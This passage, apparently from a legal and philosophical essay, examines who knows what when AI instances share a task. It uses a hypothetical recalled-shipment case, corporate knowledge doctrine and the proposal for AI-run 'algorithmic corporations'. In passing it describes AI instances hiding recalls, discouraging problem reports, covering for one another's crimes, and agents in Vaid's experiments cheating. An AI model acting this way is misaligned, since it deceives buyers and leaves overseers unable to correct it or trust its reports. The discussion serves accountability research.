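Friedman and Duede warn that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, so a report that a system "was honest in 98% of tests" is of little use unless it describes the tests. The assessor should record at least the four items below. The last column gives an invented record for variant 2.

| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | Whether the verdict concerns a model, an instance, a thread or the arrangement, with the model version and all instructions, including those between instances | The coordinating instance, when it told the user that the firm may sell; it had not told subagents to withhold problems |
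| Stores connected | What each store contained, who could write to it, and when the software searched it | Shared memory, which all three instances could write to; the software searched it only at the start, before the subagents filed their notes |
| What each instance had read | The full context at the time of the behaviour, including any labels on other instances' work | A: the recall notices. B: the delivery papers. Coordinating instance: the user's question and a search result with no relevant notes |
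| Interventions tried | Every change, what stayed the same, and the results, including changes that had no effect | With a second search just before the answer, it withheld the shipment in 19 of 20 trials; with the second search but no recall note, in 1 of 20 |

The record shows that the coordinating instance didn't lie and that changing when the software searches would probably fix the fault. Someone who counts shared memory as part of the agent may still say that the arrangement contradicted its own notes, and can check that claim against the same entries. Researchers who use the case to test a deception detector should label the answer as false but not deceptive.

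## Assigning responsibility when knowledge is spread out

Suppose the wholesaler trusts the answer and sells the shipment, and the buyer sues. If the contract promised goods that no maker had recalled, the wholesaler has broken it, regardless of what anyone knew. A negligence claim depends on whether the wholesaler took reasonable care. But for a claim such as fraud, a court has to decide what the wholesaler knew, and in variant 1 only two software instances had read the relevant facts. Courts have long faced a similar problem with companies, which can learn things only through the people who work for them.

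### What a company knows

The basic rule is *imputation*: what employees learn in doing their jobs counts as the company's knowledge, even if they don't see why it matters. Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Interprets Corporate Knowledge And Materiality Under FCA* (2004) describes a case in which a US government contractor wrongly certified that it had no conflict of interest. The court held that the contractor knew the certificate was false because one employee knew about the conflict, even though nothing showed that this employee had heard of the certificate. But courts generally don't impute what employees learn outside the scope of their jobs, or what they hide while acting against the company for their own benefit.

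The *collective knowledge doctrine* goes further by adding together what different employees know. The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. American banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer handed a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until it received a subpoena in 1985. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule.

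The appeals court approved this instruction. It reasoned that large companies divide information among their staff, and that they can't plead innocence on the grounds that no one person put the pieces together. The resulting "knowledge" is much like distributed knowledge, which a group can have even when none of its members can act on it. But the court was deciding what to hold the bank responsible for, which didn't require it to claim that the bank had a mind that combined the pieces.

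### Why added-up knowledge does not prove intent

To be guilty, the bank also had to have broken the law willfully, and the judge told the jury to decide this separately. Jurors could find willfulness in an employee who deliberately failed to file a report, or in the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. A former teller testified that a head teller had once chosen not to report McDonough because he was "a good customer". Even so, the jury acquitted the head teller and McDonough, and convicted only the bank.

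In 2010 another federal appeals court rejected a similar instruction in a fraud case. Science Applications International Corporation had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the recycling of radioactive materials while also working for companies with an interest in the subject. Its contracts required it to disclose such conflicts. The trial judge told the jury to pool all the employees' knowledge, and allowed it to find that the company had acted knowingly if the combined knowledge gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims.

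The D.C. Circuit (2010) threw out the fraud verdict because the jury instruction allowed a finding of fraud even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicts, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. A failure of communication could therefore have counted as a knowing falsehood. The court quoted an earlier warning against "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". It upheld the breach of contract verdict, which didn't require proof of what the company knew.

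The court distinguished the bank's case partly because willfulness there depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. It also explained that companies couldn't protect themselves by arranging to stay ignorant. The fraud statute covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government can try to prove either by showing that a company's structure kept it from learning the facts.

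### The two rules in the shipment case

Suppose a court treated the subagents as employees. In variant 1, subagent A's knowledge of the recall and subagent B's knowledge of the lot number would each count as the wholesaler's. Legal rules differ on whether the court may combine them. If the rule requires at least one employee to have known that the shipment was under recall, the wholesaler didn't knowingly sell recalled goods. If the rule lets the court combine what A and B knew, the wholesaler did knowingly sell them. The buyer would still need evidence that someone meant to deceive, or that the wholesaler was flagrantly indifferent, perhaps because it had ignored complaints about missing reports.

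The D.C. Circuit's approach seems better suited to arrangements of AI instances. The instances may read thousands of documents in an afternoon, and their logs may preserve all of them. After an accident, someone who searches the logs will often be able to find facts that together amounted to a warning. If courts treated every such set of facts as the operator's knowledge, it would be hard to distinguish a fraud case from a case about poor software.

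A court could reach a different result in Variant 4, where an instruction not to report problems kept the facts from the instance that answered. If a manager at the wholesaler wrote that instruction, or saw it and left it in place, that would be evidence of deliberate ignorance. If the coordinating instance wrote it and no person noticed, the court would first have to decide whether the instance's choice counts as the wholesaler's.

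### Recent rulings and guidance

Most rulings so far concern statements AI systems made to the public. In a 2024 Canadian case described in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In May 2026, a German appeals court ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop making false claims after its chatbot credited two doctors with specialist titles they didn't hold. That judgment was not yet final when Eckert (2026) described it in *Liability for AI*. ASIS International reports that in June another court attributed the AI summaries in Google's search results directly to Google, which said it would appeal.

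These rulings don't imply that a business knows whatever its AI system has read. A Delaware decision of March 2026 is more relevant to knowledge. According to Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You*, the court found that a chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement. But the chat records were evidence of the executive's state of mind, and the court didn't impute the chatbot's information to the company.

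The government-supported UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on harms that nobody caused deliberately. Its position, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), is that existing contract and tort law will cover most cases. The statement doesn't bind courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The January draft noted that AI has no separate legal personality (discussed in Ashurst's *AI*), so the comparison between subagents and employees is only an analogy.

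None of these rulings decides whether an operator knows a fact that only a subagent has read. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) recommends that the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If the law did so, courts might impute an AI agent's knowledge to its deployer, but they would still have to choose between the two rules in a case like variant 1.

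### Holding only people responsible

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) would mostly avoid asking what the software knew. They think current AI programs don't have intentions the way people do. If liability depended on intention, a business could escape it by replacing staff with software. They propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or judge the people who design and use the program by what a reasonable person would have done.

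Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers a human defendant's state of mind. If people could be liable for honest mistakes in what they say, they might be afraid to speak at all, so courts accept that some harmful speech will go unpunished. Software has no freedom of speech to protect. They conclude that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent, and that a business can't escape a contract by claiming it didn't know what its AI agent was doing.

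This approach works well for variants 1 and 2. The court would ask whether a careful wholesaler would have made sure that recall notices reached whatever approves its sales. Which instance had read what would matter only as evidence of how the system failed. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a related argument that AI developers shouldn't escape liability for negligence just because the exact way their system caused harm was new or obscure. Without that rule, the wholesaler's software supplier might argue that nobody could have predicted this note would go missing between these two instances.

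The approach has more trouble with variant 4. A court that looks only at foreseeable results might treat a lost report and a deliberately discouraged one alike, though the second suggests that the system will resist repair. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) preserves more of this distinction by proposing a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It would attribute that conduct to people or companies without making the system a legal person.

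### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think that holding people responsible is necessary but won't be enough. They distinguish two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity connects each AI action to a human who can answer for it, much as a bank must know who is behind an account. *Thick* identity divides AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that courts can impose penalties on the systems themselves.

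To explain why thin identity isn't enough, Arbel and colleagues imagine a legal system in which only Walmart could be liable when one of its employees commits murder. Walmart can screen and supervise its staff, but it can't watch everything they do. The employee can prevent the murder by not committing it. Arbel and colleagues expect AI agents to create the same problem, because people use them to avoid making or checking every decision.

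The example of the twins Anna and Betty showed that penalties work only if they reach the right unit. If the twins care only that one of them gets what she wants, the law would have to punish both, because Anna may confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty her property before anyone can seize it.

The same problem could arise with copies of a model. If the wholesaler shut down an instance for hiding recalls, this might deter another copy that cared about the first one's survival, but it wouldn't deter a copy that cared only about getting sales approved, no matter which instance did it.

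### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues don't expect courts to work out which copies share goals. They propose a new kind of company, the *algorithmic corporation*, that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners, which would provide thin identity.

The company would act through digital keys. An AI manager would hold the main key and could give other instances limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the permission before accepting an instruction, without having to know which instance sent it or whether it was the same one as yesterday. Any action with a valid permission would count as the company's own, so the company couldn't disown it by blaming a subagent.

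This is supposed to produce thick identity because AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal. If a manager gives full control to an instance with different goals, that instance can spend everything on its own goals, and the manager has no legal remedy. In one example, a copy of Claude that wants to book a flight to Istanbul holds the main key, and another copy wants to book a flight to Copenhagen. The first might let the second look up cars to the airport but not buy tickets. As managers learn which instances to trust, the instances with the most control of a company should come to share its goals, while others do limited work in return for some use of its resources.

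If managers choose badly, competition is meant to eliminate their companies. A company whose instances have conflicting goals will waste its assets until it can't pay for the computing power it runs on. The surviving companies should be those that pursue coherent goals, and they should take care to avoid harm because damages would come out of the resources they need.

### Whether AIs would respond to penalties

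The proposal depends on AIs changing their behaviour to avoid penalties. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already work around obstacles and respond to disincentives, and they have built a public simulation in which language models change their choices when the legal consequences change. An AI only has to learn of the penalty and act as though it would get in the way of its goals, so they don't need to assume that AIs feel fear.

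The simulation is reasonable evidence that a model can take a stated penalty into account. Real penalties are less obvious because they may be missing from the prompt, the chance of getting caught is unclear, and a court may take years to impose them. An instance that aims only to close a sale by Friday loses nothing if the company pays damages next year. An AI manager with long-term plans has more to lose, so the argument is stronger for managers than for subagents. In Vaid's programming experiments, about a third of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat get rejected later cheated themselves, although they had no property at stake.

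A further difficulty is that the assets meant to motivate the AIs belong to the human owners. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner who doesn't share the AI's goals might take all the money out and close the company. An AI that expected this would have less reason to protect the assets. They reply that the owner of a profitable company might let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. That may be right, but it makes the incentive depend on the owner's generosity or self-interest. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, suggest designing AI agents to obey the law, an approach that doesn't depend on property.

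### Whether competition would remove incoherent groups

Competition removes companies that run out of money, and these aren't always the incoherent ones. A company whose instances work against each other could survive for years with a rich owner or weak rivals. A coherent company could also do well by causing harm. If selling recalled goods is profitable and buyers rarely find out, competition will favour companies that are good at it. Damages correct this only if courts hold enough of these companies liable and the companies can pay.

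Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability, so that they normally risk only what they have invested. Courts could still reach an owner's other property if, for example, the owner had underfunded the company or used it to hide fraud. Without strict rules of this kind, an owner could put very little money into a company that did dangerous work. Competition works by letting badly run companies fail, so it offers no protection against a first failure that is catastrophic.

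Shared goals may not be enough either. Jørgensen and colleagues showed that two agents with the same goal can get stuck in a worse outcome that a single agent would avoid. A company run entirely by instances that want to avoid fines might therefore keep incurring them, because no instance gains by changing its behaviour alone. Arbel and colleagues could make a weaker claim, that the company as a whole will usually respond to penalties, as human companies often do even though their employees want different things. This is plausible, but the argument relies on economic theory and the comparison with human firms. A useful test would be to let AI-run companies compete in a simulated market with fines, and see whether the survivors respond to the fines more consistently than the companies that failed.

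The comparison with human firms is also imperfect. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. Courts can find, question, prosecute and replace these people. The register would give an algorithmic corporation a human owner, but that owner might know nothing about the decision that caused the harm.

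### What an algorithmic corporation would know

Even if the proposal worked as planned, it wouldn't settle what the company knew about lot 7. Thick identity groups instances by their goals, and A and B could share every goal without having read the same things. The usual rule of imputation wouldn't help, because the law would recognise no one inside the company whose knowledge a court could impute to it. The court would have to add up everything the instances had read, treat each instance's context as an employee's knowledge, or ask only what a careful company would have found out. The company's signed records would show which instance had permission to approve the sale, but not whether that instance had read the recall notice.
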